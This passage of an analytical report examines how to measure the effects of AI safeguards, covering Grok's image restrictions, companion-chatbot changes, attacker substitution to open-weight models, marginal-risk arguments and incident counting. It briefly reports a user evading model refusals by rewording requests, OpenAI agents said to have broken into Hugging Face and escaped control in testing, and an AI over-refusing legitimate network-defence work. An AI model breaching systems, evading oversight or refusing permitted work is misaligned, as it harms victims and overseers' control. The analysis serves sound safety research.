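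Press coverage could have raised the numbers by showing more people what Grok could do, or lowered them by warning people of the consequences. Governments also acted at about the same time as X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend after the limit to paying users, and India announced that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts, according to SpaceDaily. We therefore can't attribute the whole fall in volume to X's restrictions.

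Removals could also have lowered the sexualised share, if X deleted the worst images before AI Forensics collected its January sample. But if 53 of every 100 images were revealing at first, X would have had to delete about 48 of those 53 within a day or two to bring the share below 10 percent. It was much slower than that to remove sexualised images of children, which it had far stronger reasons to delete. The CCDH found 101 such images in its sample, and 29 of them were still public on January 15, according to Holyrood, a week or more after Grok made them.

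A change in definition cannot easily explain the fall either, because AI Forensics reports the same measure, minimal attire, for both dates. Its brief gives no sample size for January, but a drop from about half to under a tenth would be obvious even in a sample of 100 images.

### Why a quick reversal is stronger evidence

On X, sexualised images surged after a launch without effective safeguards and fell after the company added some, all within about three weeks. Researchers sometimes create such a sequence deliberately, in what is called a reversal design. They introduce a change, undo it and check whether the outcome changes and then reverses. Any explanation other than the safeguards has to account for both the rise and the fall. User growth on X, for example, could explain more images in January but not a sudden drop two weeks later. The short interval also rules out most slow changes,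 such as improvements in the underlying technology.

The second change was a response to the first. X restricted Grok because the images had become a scandal. So if an unrelated event had a 1 in 10 chance of coinciding with each change, the two coincidences wouldn't be independent, and the chance of coincidence explaining both would be higher than 1 in 100. If outrage tends to peak when a fad does, companies will tend to act just as the fad is about to fade, and their restrictions will appear to work even if they do nothing. Researchers running a planned reversal avoid this problem by choosing the dates in advance.

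X also never removed the feature. It limited it to paying users and then filtered it, so the first restriction could have operated alone for at most six days. Daily totals and shares for those days would help to separate the effects of the two restrictions.

The evidence is strong that X's restrictions together greatly reduced the number of sexualised images Grok posted on X, but too weak to estimate by how much. The counts cover only what was public on X, so they exclude private use of Grok's app and website, and deepfake forums like those studied in Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

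### Restrictions on companion chatbots

Grok's restrictions limited people who were making images of others. Restrictions on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, partners or therapists, often limit the same people they are meant to protect. If the restrictions distress those people, that distress offsets some of the safeguard's benefits.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), the broadest study of these changes, compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. Fifteen of the changes were for safety or regulatory compliance. Replika, for example, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and ChatGPT began to redirect some emotionally sensitive conversations to different models. Character.AI came under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old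 user. It limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then barred them from open-ended chat, as it had announced in October 2025. Most of the other changes had commercial or technical reasons, such as a company running out of money or replacing an old model.

### How the study measured distress

Do and colleagues had enough data to analyse 19 of the 30 cases. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the chatbots, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Automated classifiers estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness. The researchers measured grief separately, using a list of words scored for positivity and emotional intensity.

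The study used an interrupted time series analysis, which projects the trend from before a change and looks for a sudden jump on the day of the change, followed by a faster or slower trend. To allow for news events and other background shifts, the model also included posts from three communities discussing films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, which the changes did not directly affect.

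In the average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent immediately after the change, while the odds rose by 5.8 percent for stress and 11.5 percent for suicidal thoughts. These increases are relative, so if the classifier had flagged 2 percent of posts as expressing suicidal thoughts before a change, it would have flagged about 2.2 percent afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 1 percent decrease to a 25 percent increase. Depression and loneliness showed no clear jump in the average case.

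The effects seemed to depend on how a company made the change. When it removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or romantic conversation, the effect on the odds of suicidal expression was 46 percent higher than in other cases. When users got no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations, the effect on the odds of loneliness was 49 percent higher. Some of these differences shrank over the following two weeks. If the differences are causal, a company could reduce the harm from introducing a safeguard without weakening it, for instance by letting users keep their chat histories.

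### What the study can and cannot attribute

The sudden jumps are reasonable evidence that the changes altered what people wrote, because a gradual shift such as rising loneliness would already be part of the projected trend. But the jumps do not show that individuals became more distressed, because different people may have been posting before and after. When a company removes a popular companion, upset users come to Reddit to complain while contented ones have no reason to post, so the share of distressed posts could rise even if everyone felt the same as the week before.

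The classifiers may also have mistaken talk of loss for mental illness. Do and colleagues report an accuracy of about 90 percent in earlier tests. If 2 percent of posts express suicidal thoughts, and the classifier correctly labels 90 percent of those posts and 90 percent of the rest, it would flag 11.6 percent of all posts, and about five in six flags would be wrong. Users often describe the loss of a companion as a death, so more such posts could increase false flags without any increase in suicidal thoughts.

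The choice of cases probably makes the average effect look worse. Do and colleagues included a change only if it ended users' access to the companion altogether or drew a documented negative reaction, so a restriction that users accepted quietly would not be in the data.

The study's biggest limitation for judging safeguards is that it gives one average for all kinds of change and does not separate safety restrictions from bankruptcies and product updates. Even a separate result for the safety and compliance category would be hard to interpret, because that category includes changes made to satisfy app stores and copyright owners. The analysis also gives each change a single starting date and does not model later reversals. For example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Researchers could check whether distress rose and fell with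 that update, much as the image counts did on X.

The study also measures distress after a restriction but not the harm the restriction may prevent. If a restriction keeps a vulnerable teenager from becoming dependent on a chatbot or receiving dangerous advice, the benefit may take months to appear and leave no trace on Reddit. A short rise in distress therefore doesn't establish whether a safeguard reduces harm overall.

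### Character.AI's limits on minors

Do and colleagues discuss Character.AI's limits as an example but do not estimate their effect. They cite other research that found losing access highly distressing for some users. In their own analysis, changes that directly affected minors or other vulnerable groups did not produce clearly larger jumps in distress than other changes. This is only slightly reassuring, because there were few such cases and a Reddit community mixes posts from teenagers who lost access with posts from adults who kept it.

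The age limit allows a better comparison. The company withdrew open-ended chat only from users under 18, and those just under the limit are otherwise much like those just over it. With access to the company's records and a later survey, researchers could compare the wellbeing of the two groups. They would have to allow for minors who kept access by lying about their age, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. They would also need a great many users to detect a change in something as rare as suicide, so they would probably have to start with more common outcomes, such as loneliness or lost sleep.

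## Whether blocked users turn to other tools

When Grok stopped editing photos on X to undress strangers, some users probably lost interest, and others may have gone to another app. A safeguard achieves less when the people it blocks can get the same help elsewhere.

### How substitution shrinks a safeguard's effect

The worked example of expected harm assumed ten attempts a year and 1,000 units of damage per success. Expected harm was 200 units with the guarded model, which gave each attempt a 2 percent chance of success, and 400 with the unguarded model, which gave it a 4 percent chance. Suppose another tool offers a 3 percent chance. Attackers who know of it will choose it over the guarded model, so expected harm with the safeguard on is 10 × 1,000 × 0.03 = 300 units. If the company withdraws the safeguard, they return to its model and expected harm rises to 400. Withdrawal therefore adds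 100 units of expected harm, rather than the 200 it would add if attackers had no other tool.

Often only some attackers will switch. If s is the share who do, the substitution rate, then

safeguard effect = a × D × [(p_unguarded − p_guarded) − s × (p_other − p_guarded)]

As before, a is attempts per year and D is damage per success. Each p is the chance of success with that tool. The formula applies when the other tool is better than the guarded model but no better than the unguarded one.

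| Chance of success with the other tool | Share who switch | Harm with the safeguard | Added by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| 3% | 40% | 240 | 160 |
| 3% | 100% | 300 | 100 |
| 4% | 40% | 280 | 120 |
| 4% | 100% | 400 | 0 |

A company therefore needs to know how many people would switch and how good the tool they would switch to is. Even if everyone switches to the 3 percent tool, the safeguard keeps half its effect.

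Switching also takes time. Suppose attackers spend five of their 20 weeks on the guarded model before switching. Those weeks add 0.5 percentage points to their chance of success, and the remaining 15 weeks with the other tool add 2.25. Harm with the safeguard is then 275 units, so withdrawing it adds 125.

Substitution can even cause a safeguard to increase harm. If a refusal prompts attackers to look for other tools and they find one that gives a 5 percent chance, harm with the safeguard is 500 units, more than the 400 without it. This can happen only if they did not already know about the better tool.

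### What keeps people from switching

Blocked users may stay with a guarded product, or give up, because other tools cost money, take skill or are less convenient. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about this in the case of fake sexual images. It draws on 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes such images, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit forums about sexual AI content, all from June to November 2025.

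Many people who wanted an image apparently could not make one. 4chan users asked for images or tools 26,523 times, and 3.7 percent of those requests got a reply containing either. For requests to generate an image, the rate was 0.4 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because the software Medeiros and colleagues used to label the posts missed some replies. But some people learn to make images. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared guides or tools.

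Commercial "nudify" apps require no skill but usually charge a fee. Posts on the Reddit forums mentioned 54 of them. Grok accounted for 13 percent of the mentions of AI models on 4chan, even though users there could download unrestricted image models for free. If people who know about unrestricted tools still use a mainstream one, convenience must matter to them, but mentioning a model doesn't prove that someone used it.

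Another tool may also give an abuser less reach. Grok posted its pictures as public replies under the victim's photo. A user who makes the same picture in another app has to publish it separately, and the victim's friends may never see it. Victims could therefore be humiliated less even if users who switch apps make as many images as before.

Fear of being traced can push some users to other tools and lead others to stop. Someone who worries about the police may avoid a service that keeps records and choose a model that runs on their own computer, even if the mainstream product would comply. A safeguard on the mainstream product then has no effect on that person. Experienced 4chan users told each other that they moved their most extreme images to Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they thought US law did not apply to it. Less careful users may stop when a warning suggests that someone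 is watching, as some did after Google changed its notices about child abuse material.

Professional criminals have more reason to persist. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that after police disrupted several services that spread malicious software, one returned within three months, another within five and a third within six. Criminals moved to rival services in the meantime, but rebuilding their methods around those services took time and effort.

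### Grok's app and website

Grok's own app and website were the easiest alternative to Grok on X. AI Forensics, which measured the fall in revealing images on X, also tested the app and website and found that they could still generate much more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, the group was still finding images from Grok's image generator that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

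Switching took little money or skill, so some blocked users probably did it. AI Forensics found that the app and website still produced such images, but it did not establish how many users moved there. People may also have been using the app and website for this all along. To tell whether users switched, researchers would need daily counts of explicit images from both, starting before X's first restriction. xAI could produce these counts from its records.

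### Deepfake forums after a new law and a site closure

Researchers have studied displacement more closely on websites that share deepfake pornography. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro examined two events a week apart. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The president had already indicated that he would sign it. On May 5, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down after losing a service provider. Nobody has confirmed that the Act caused the closure, and the researchers treated the two events as a single shock.

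They then counted new posts on 4chan and two other sites for 48 weeks, 23 of them after the House vote. They left the other two sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. On those two, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

To allow for the sites' general growth, the researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected groups that stands in for what the affected group would have done. It works as follows:

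1. Choose the affected series, such as weekly posts in a site's deepfake section.
2. Collect the same data for sections of that site devoted to other pornography, which the shock should not have affected.
3. Find weights for those sections, none negative and all adding up to 1, so that their weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock.
4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the weighted average for each week afterwards. This is the counterfactual.
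5. Subtract it from the number of posts the deepfake section actually received.

For week t, the estimated effect is

effectₜ = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + … + wₙXₙₜ)

where Y is the deepfake section's posts, each X is another section's posts and each w is a weight. If two sections with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 received 1,000 and 500 posts, the counterfactual would be 800. A deepfake section with 1,000 posts that week would be 200 above it.

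To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Cuevas and Ribeiro repeated the procedure for each comparison section, as if the shock had hit that section instead. Each time, they divided the average squared gap after the shock by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means a section followed its synthetic control closely before the shock and diverged from it afterward. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan only ten sections were suitable, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1 however large the effect.

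| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
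| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Activity was above the counterfactual in six of the seven series, and five of those increases were the most extreme results their tests could give. Posts about celebrities on Website B fell below it, but chance could explain the difference. Users of that site choose their own labels, so some may have started to label the same pictures differently. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests board and found that 86 percent asked for fake explicit images, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

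The timing fits less neatly, because Website A's deepfake section began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline on March 16 for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the shock to March 16, the average gap in posts hardly changed, at 763 a week. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, which makes its weekly figures around the vote harder to interpret.

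Cuevas and Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites. The study gives good evidence that the pressure failed to suppress activity on these three sites, but weaker evidence that people moved, because it did not follow individual users. The increase also looks too large for displacement alone. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while weekly posts on Website A alone rose by more than five times that number. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, but much of the increase probably came from the spread of AI image tools. The synthetic control cannot remove that trend, because better deepfake tools would increase posts in deepfake sections without affecting other pornography.

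### Why the forum study does not test a model's safeguard

MrDeepfakes was a forum where people shared images and found others who made them. Its closure did not take away anyone's image generator, and former users needed only an account on another forum. A safeguard on a model stops users from making the image with that model, so they have to find another tool that works as well. This may be harder than changing forums, or about as easy if they can find another app with a quick search.

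The study was also an early test of the law, so it cannot show what happens when sites enforce the rule on removing images. According to Medeiros and colleagues, the platforms' duty to remove images began only on May 19, 2026, more than seven months after the forum data end. Cuevas and Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking images down. As far as they could tell, Website A ignored removal requests, and threads on 4chan usually disappeared before a request could take effect.

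A closer parallel to an AI safeguard comes from Civitai, a website where users share image models they have trained. In May 2025 it removed models designed to imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of image-making tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that some Civitai users had moved there. But their data begin in June, so they have no level from before the removal to compare with. One July comment suggests that users could not replace everything Civitai removed. Its writer reported finding no replacements for two of the missing celebrity models, and said people now had to make replacements privately.

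### Open-weight models as the alternative

For hacking, the obvious alternative to a guarded product is an open-weight model. The further open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, the less they reduce a safeguard's effect. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The estimated lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

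AISI based the estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It did less well in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run of the simulation cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests, as DeepSeek's model refused only occasionally and AISI then asked again.

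A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes tests of a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026), had models attack 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was the ability to run any code the attacker chose, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 achieved on none. An open-weight model was therefore a poor substitute for an attacker who needed that ability in July.

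By the end of the year, openly available models were a better alternative for blocked users. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well in three new simulations as a leading closed model from June. AISI concluded in December that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable.

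Other estimates vary with the test:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag near the top of AISI's range.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on general capability on December 3.
- *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

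A safeguard that blocks dangerous help from a new closed model may therefore be useful for only a limited time. In the worked example, suppose all blocked attackers use an open-weight model that gives a 3 percent chance of success, and in six months a new one gives 4 percent. Withdrawing the safeguard today would add 100 units of harm a year for half a year, or 50 units, and none after that. The delay is most valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

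Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests as released. In July 2026 a pilot counter-terrorism benchmark tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with requests for help in preparing terrorist acts. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave more help than an ordinary web search would. One of the two safest models was open-weight, but two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The testers sent each request once and tried no jailbreaks, so persistent users would probably get more help. A user refused by one model can also try others, and needs only one that complies.

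Attackers do use these alternatives. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said attackers' costs were falling largely because of widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' models, so their customers may escape an account ban or identity check but still face any safeguard built into the model itself.

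This account confirms that attackers use both routes, but not that safeguards drove them to do so. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. The centre also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. An older or weaker model may be good enough for ordinary attacks like these, so a lag of several months offers less protection against them than against the most difficult ones.

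### The marginal risk argument

These findings support the main argument for loosening safeguards. If a free model already gives the same help and nobody can withdraw it, a company that blocks the same request prevents nothing. Its safeguard can still block legitimate work, as when an AI refused about one in eight requests from students who were defending computer networks. A refusal may also lead a would-be attacker to leave a service that monitors its users and run a model on a private computer, where nobody is watching. On this view, companies should judge a safeguard by the marginal risk of going without it.

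In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues based a framework for open-weight models on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. For each kind of misuse, an assessor would compare the model with those tools and consider existing defences and how easily those defences could adapt. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The framework requires the added risk to be measured and does not assume that it is small.

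Uren goes further, arguing that open-weight models have made strong safeguards on closed ones largely futile for cybersecurity, and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. His main example is a man with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten of his requests as violations, and each time he got past the refusal by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. Uren argues that the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

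That may be true, but the man in this case used guarded products and had little reason to leave them, because they rarely stopped him. The case is evidence that those safeguards were easy to evade, not that blocked users switch to other tools. Nobody knows whether he would have set up another model if the safeguards had worked.

OpenAI's safety framework takes marginal risk into account by letting the company adjust its safeguards in response to rivals' releases, provided that overall risk does not increase and OpenAI stays more protective than its rivals. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, since one company's pause achieves less if its competitors carry on.

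Critics can object that each developer will cite the others to justify withdrawing its safeguard, until the baseline has risen. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, each with a safeguard that limits attackers to a 2 percent chance of success, and no other tool gives them a better chance. If one company withdraws its safeguard, attackers move to its model and harm rises from 200 units to 400. Each of the other four can then truthfully claim that withdrawing its own safeguard adds no harm. Once all five have done so, no company can reduce harm by restoring its safeguard alone, although together they could halve it.

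Defenders of OpenAI's rule can reply that it prevents this sequence from starting, because a company that must stay more protective than its rivals cannot be the first to withdraw safeguards and can follow the weakest rival only part of the way. They can add that a company gains nothing by ignoring published weights, since these permanently raise the baseline either way.

The reply is convincing for published weights but less so for a rival's lapse, which may be temporary. X restricted Grok within about two weeks of the surge in sexualised images. If other companies had loosened their filters in the meantime and kept them loose, the abuse could have moved to their products once X acted. The rule would have to require a company to tighten its safeguards again as soon as the rival does. A company could also count only alternatives that nobody can withdraw, which would stop developers from citing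 one another's reversible decisions.

Matching a rival's weaker safeguards can increase harm if only some blocked users would switch to the rival. Suppose a rival's model gives attackers a 3 percent chance of success, only 40 percent of those blocked by OpenAI would move to it, and expected harm is 240 units. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own model also gives a 3 percent chance, expected harm rises to 300 units, because the people who would have stayed with the guarded model now get more help. OpenAI can meet its condition that overall risk must not increase only if almost everyone it blocks already goes to the rival, and the rival's weaker safeguards are not enough to show that they do.

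### Data that would measure the substitution rate

The easiest way to measure the substitution rate is to divide the extra misuse that appears elsewhere by the misuse a safeguard stopped. If X's filter stopped 100,000 abusive image requests a day and Grok's app then made 30,000 more abusive images a day than expected, the rate for that route would be 30 percent. Researchers would need X's count of stopped requests, xAI's count of abusive images made in the app, and a forecast of how many the app would have made without X's filter. They could use other uses of the app to build a synthetic control for the forecast.

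It is harder to see when blocked users move to another company's tool. Two developers could compare encrypted fingerprints of the requests they block and receive to measure how often a request blocked by one reaches the other within a day. This would miss people who reword the request. Researchers could detect some of the missed moves by recording the browsing of volunteers. That could work for common harms such as nude images, but too few volunteers would be planning violence for it to help there.

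Researchers also need to start collecting data before a safeguard changes, which was not possible in the Civitai study. Companies could help by telling researchers about planned changes in advance. Data on how well the alternative tools work are just as important, since someone who moves to a worse tool may still fail to do what they were blocked from doing.

Some use of open-weight models will remain untracked, because developers have no logs from people who run the models at home, and download counts don't show whether a user is a criminal or a student. But a lower limit on the rate of switching can narrow the estimate. If records showed that at least 40 percent of blocked attackers moved to the 3 percent tool and the rest were untraceable, withdrawing the safeguard in the example would add between 100 and 160 units of harm a year.

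## What incident records and case investigations can show

Misuse often leaves a trace in news reports, company logs, police files or court papers, so researchers can look there for the effects of a company withdrawing a safeguard. But they can count only the cases that somebody noticed, and safeguards can change how much misuse people notice.

### Who keeps records, and what they miss

Public incident databases collect cases mainly from the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to summarise and classify incidents from press articles. Such databases will almost certainly include a scandal at a famous company, but they will miss the case of a pensioner who never learns that a scammer cloned her grandson's voice.

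Entries also differ enormously in size. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* covers about 3 million images, but it counts as one entry, just as a single faked photo of one person would. The entry describes all the images as non-consensual, although its figure matches the estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which counted images regardless of consent. Anyone using such a database to track harm should add up victims or losses where possible, rather than count entries, and divide by how much people used AI in the same period. They should also check how much press coverage AI was getting, because more coverage can increase the number of entries even when harm hasn't changed.

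Developers' misuse reports draw on logs that outsiders never see. A case appears if the company's monitoring flags an account, staff investigate it and the company decides to publish. The reports leave out misuse that looked innocent, misuse spread across several companies' products, and anything done with an open-weight model on a private computer. To compare models, case counts should be divided by how much each model was used, preferably in hours or requests, since an account may belong to one student or to a gang running hundreds of agents.

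Companies also choose what to disclose about their own agents' misbehaviour. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that it had been transparent and had published its own report and an independent one. Even a full list would not show how often such incidents occur unless the number of tests was also known. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

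Police forces and regulators count the crimes and data breaches that victims report, so they miss cases where the victim never noticed or was too embarrassed to come forward. Dividing these counts by the number of people or organisations at risk gives a rate, such as frauds per 100,000 residents. An AI company can't change these figures by changing its monitoring, so they are a useful check on its own reports. However, the records rarely show whether the offender used AI, let alone which model. If frauds committed with one chatbot make up 2 percent of all reported frauds, a 50 percent increase in them raises the total by only 1 percent, which is too small to notice.

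Sometimes only the developer can identify the model behind an incident. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

### When the safeguard is also the counter

Monitoring is a safeguard, but it is also how a company counts misuse. If the company cuts back on monitoring, misuse may rise while recorded misuse falls:

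| | Actual cases | Share detected | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before withdrawal | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After withdrawal | 150 | 30% | 45 |

A company's records can show misuse falling by a quarter when it has actually grown by half. Conversely, a company that improves its monitoring may catch more people even as fewer misuse its model, and critics may take the rising count as proof that misuse is increasing.

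Other safeguards can have the same problem. When a filter blocks a request, it often also flags the account for investigators, so they get fewer leads when the filter is loosened. Anthropic's contractor platforms were an extreme case, since the setting that turned off the bioweapon filters also turned off logging.

A company that knows what share of cases its monitors catch can estimate the total. If the share is 30 percent, dividing 45 recorded cases by 0.30 gives the true total of 150. To estimate the share, staff can open test accounts, imitate misuse and see how many the monitors catch. They can also compare the monitors' list with reports from outside the company. Suppose the monitors identify 45 accounts, while victims and outside researchers report 20, of which 6 are also on the monitors' list. The monitors then caught 6 of 20, or 30 percent, which implies about 150 cases. This works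 only if the accounts that outsiders report are no easier for the monitors to spot than the rest. Careless people probably turn up on both lists, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

If the company has kept its logs, it can also run the same detector over conversations from before and after the change. The detector will still miss some cases, but it will miss the same kinds of cases in both periods.

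### How long a count takes

Even if every incident is detected, it takes a long time to tell whether a small monthly count has changed. Suppose incidents average 20 a month and rise to an average of 26 after a safeguard is withdrawn. If incidents occur independently, the count will rise by six or more from one month to the next about one time in five even when the average stays at 20, so comparing one month with the next provides very little evidence of a change.

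The number of months of data needed on each side of the change, n, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 26) ÷ (26 − 20)² = 7.84 × 46 ÷ 36 ≈ 10

The values 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the three-arm trial calculation. Confirming a 30 percent increase in incidents takes about ten months, in addition to ten months of earlier records. The company will probably release several new models during those twenty months, and any of them could change the incident count.

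The wait depends heavily on how common the incidents are and how much they increase. Detecting a rise from 200 to 260 a month would take only one month of data each from before and after the change, while a rise from 20 to 23 would take more than three years of each. The wait is also longer when incidents are clustered. If one gang is often behind several incidents, and the variance of the monthly counts doubles as a result, the wait grows from ten months to twenty.

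### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed record of cyber misuse from a developer. It covers 832 accounts that automated safeguards and staff investigations identified and Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

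Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, and report that the number of such attackers is growing. The rising share of risky accounts can't establish that growth, because a share can rise while the number falls. If risky accounts went from 33 out of 100 to 28 out of 50, their share would rise from 33% to 56%. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these 832 are not a count of all the misuse Anthropic found, let alone all that occurred.

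The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The study included about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about 1.3 for every one in the second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large shift, but a company that spends a year learning to recognise serious attackers might achieve much of it.

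Changes in attackers' requests are some evidence that risk really increased. Requests for help identifying accounts on a network, which suggest that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9 percent, while requests connected with phishing fell by 8.6 percent. But these changes are modest and come from the same selected accounts, and Guru and colleagues say that the most common techniques changed little. Many accounts may also have scored just below the medium-risk threshold, and if so, a small rise in scores would have moved many of them across it. The change in the average score would be a better guide.

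These findings don't measure a safeguard's effect, because the study compares two periods rather than two levels of protection. They do help a company decide which uses to watch. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was nearly ten points above the average for all accounts. The riskiest account belonged to a group that used Claude to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, but a count of banned accounts would include it as just one of 832.

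### No misuse cases on the best-guarded models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. The people responsible used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, which have Anthropic's strongest protections against cyber misuse. That case was one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission.

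The cases on the other models were serious. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, and suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Claude's ordinary safeguards evidently did not stop these operations before they did damage. If Fable's safeguards would have stopped the operations, that would be a strong argument against loosening those safeguards.

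The protections may well explain some of the difference. Outside testers who broke other leading models with few resources failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is independent reason to think it is harder to misuse. The distillation case also fits this explanation, because filters for hacking and biology are not designed to stop someone from copying a model's general abilities, but a single case is weak evidence.

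Less use could produce the same pattern. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and suspended it for more than two weeks that month, so the public could use it for at most about eleven of the 39 weeks the report covers. Mythos models were available only to vetted organisations. Suppose there were 30 cases on the other models, and Fable and Mythos together accounted for 3 percent of all use. Even with identical safeguards, we would expect only about one case on them, so finding none would not be surprising. The attackers may also have been satisfied with the older models, which clearly worked for them.

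Anthropic could also have missed cases. Someone who gets past Fable's filters has defeated one of the systems that would have drawn attention to the account. Investigations take time, so misuse that began in August might not have come to light by September. Anthropic also describes the published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. But on cyber operations, it says it found no malicious activity at all on Fable or Mythos, presumably not counting attempts that the filters blocked.

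The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and the jailbreak tests are much better. Anthropic could strengthen the comparison by publishing, for each model, how much people used it, how many people it blocked for attempted misuse and how many it caught after they had succeeded. It could also publish how many of the people blocked on Fable then went to Opus.

### The but-for test and the probability of causation

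Statistics may show that withdrawing a safeguard increased harm without identifying which cases the withdrawal caused. For a single case, lawyers and accident investigators apply the but-for test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the change. The answer again depends on a counterfactual, this time about one person or event.

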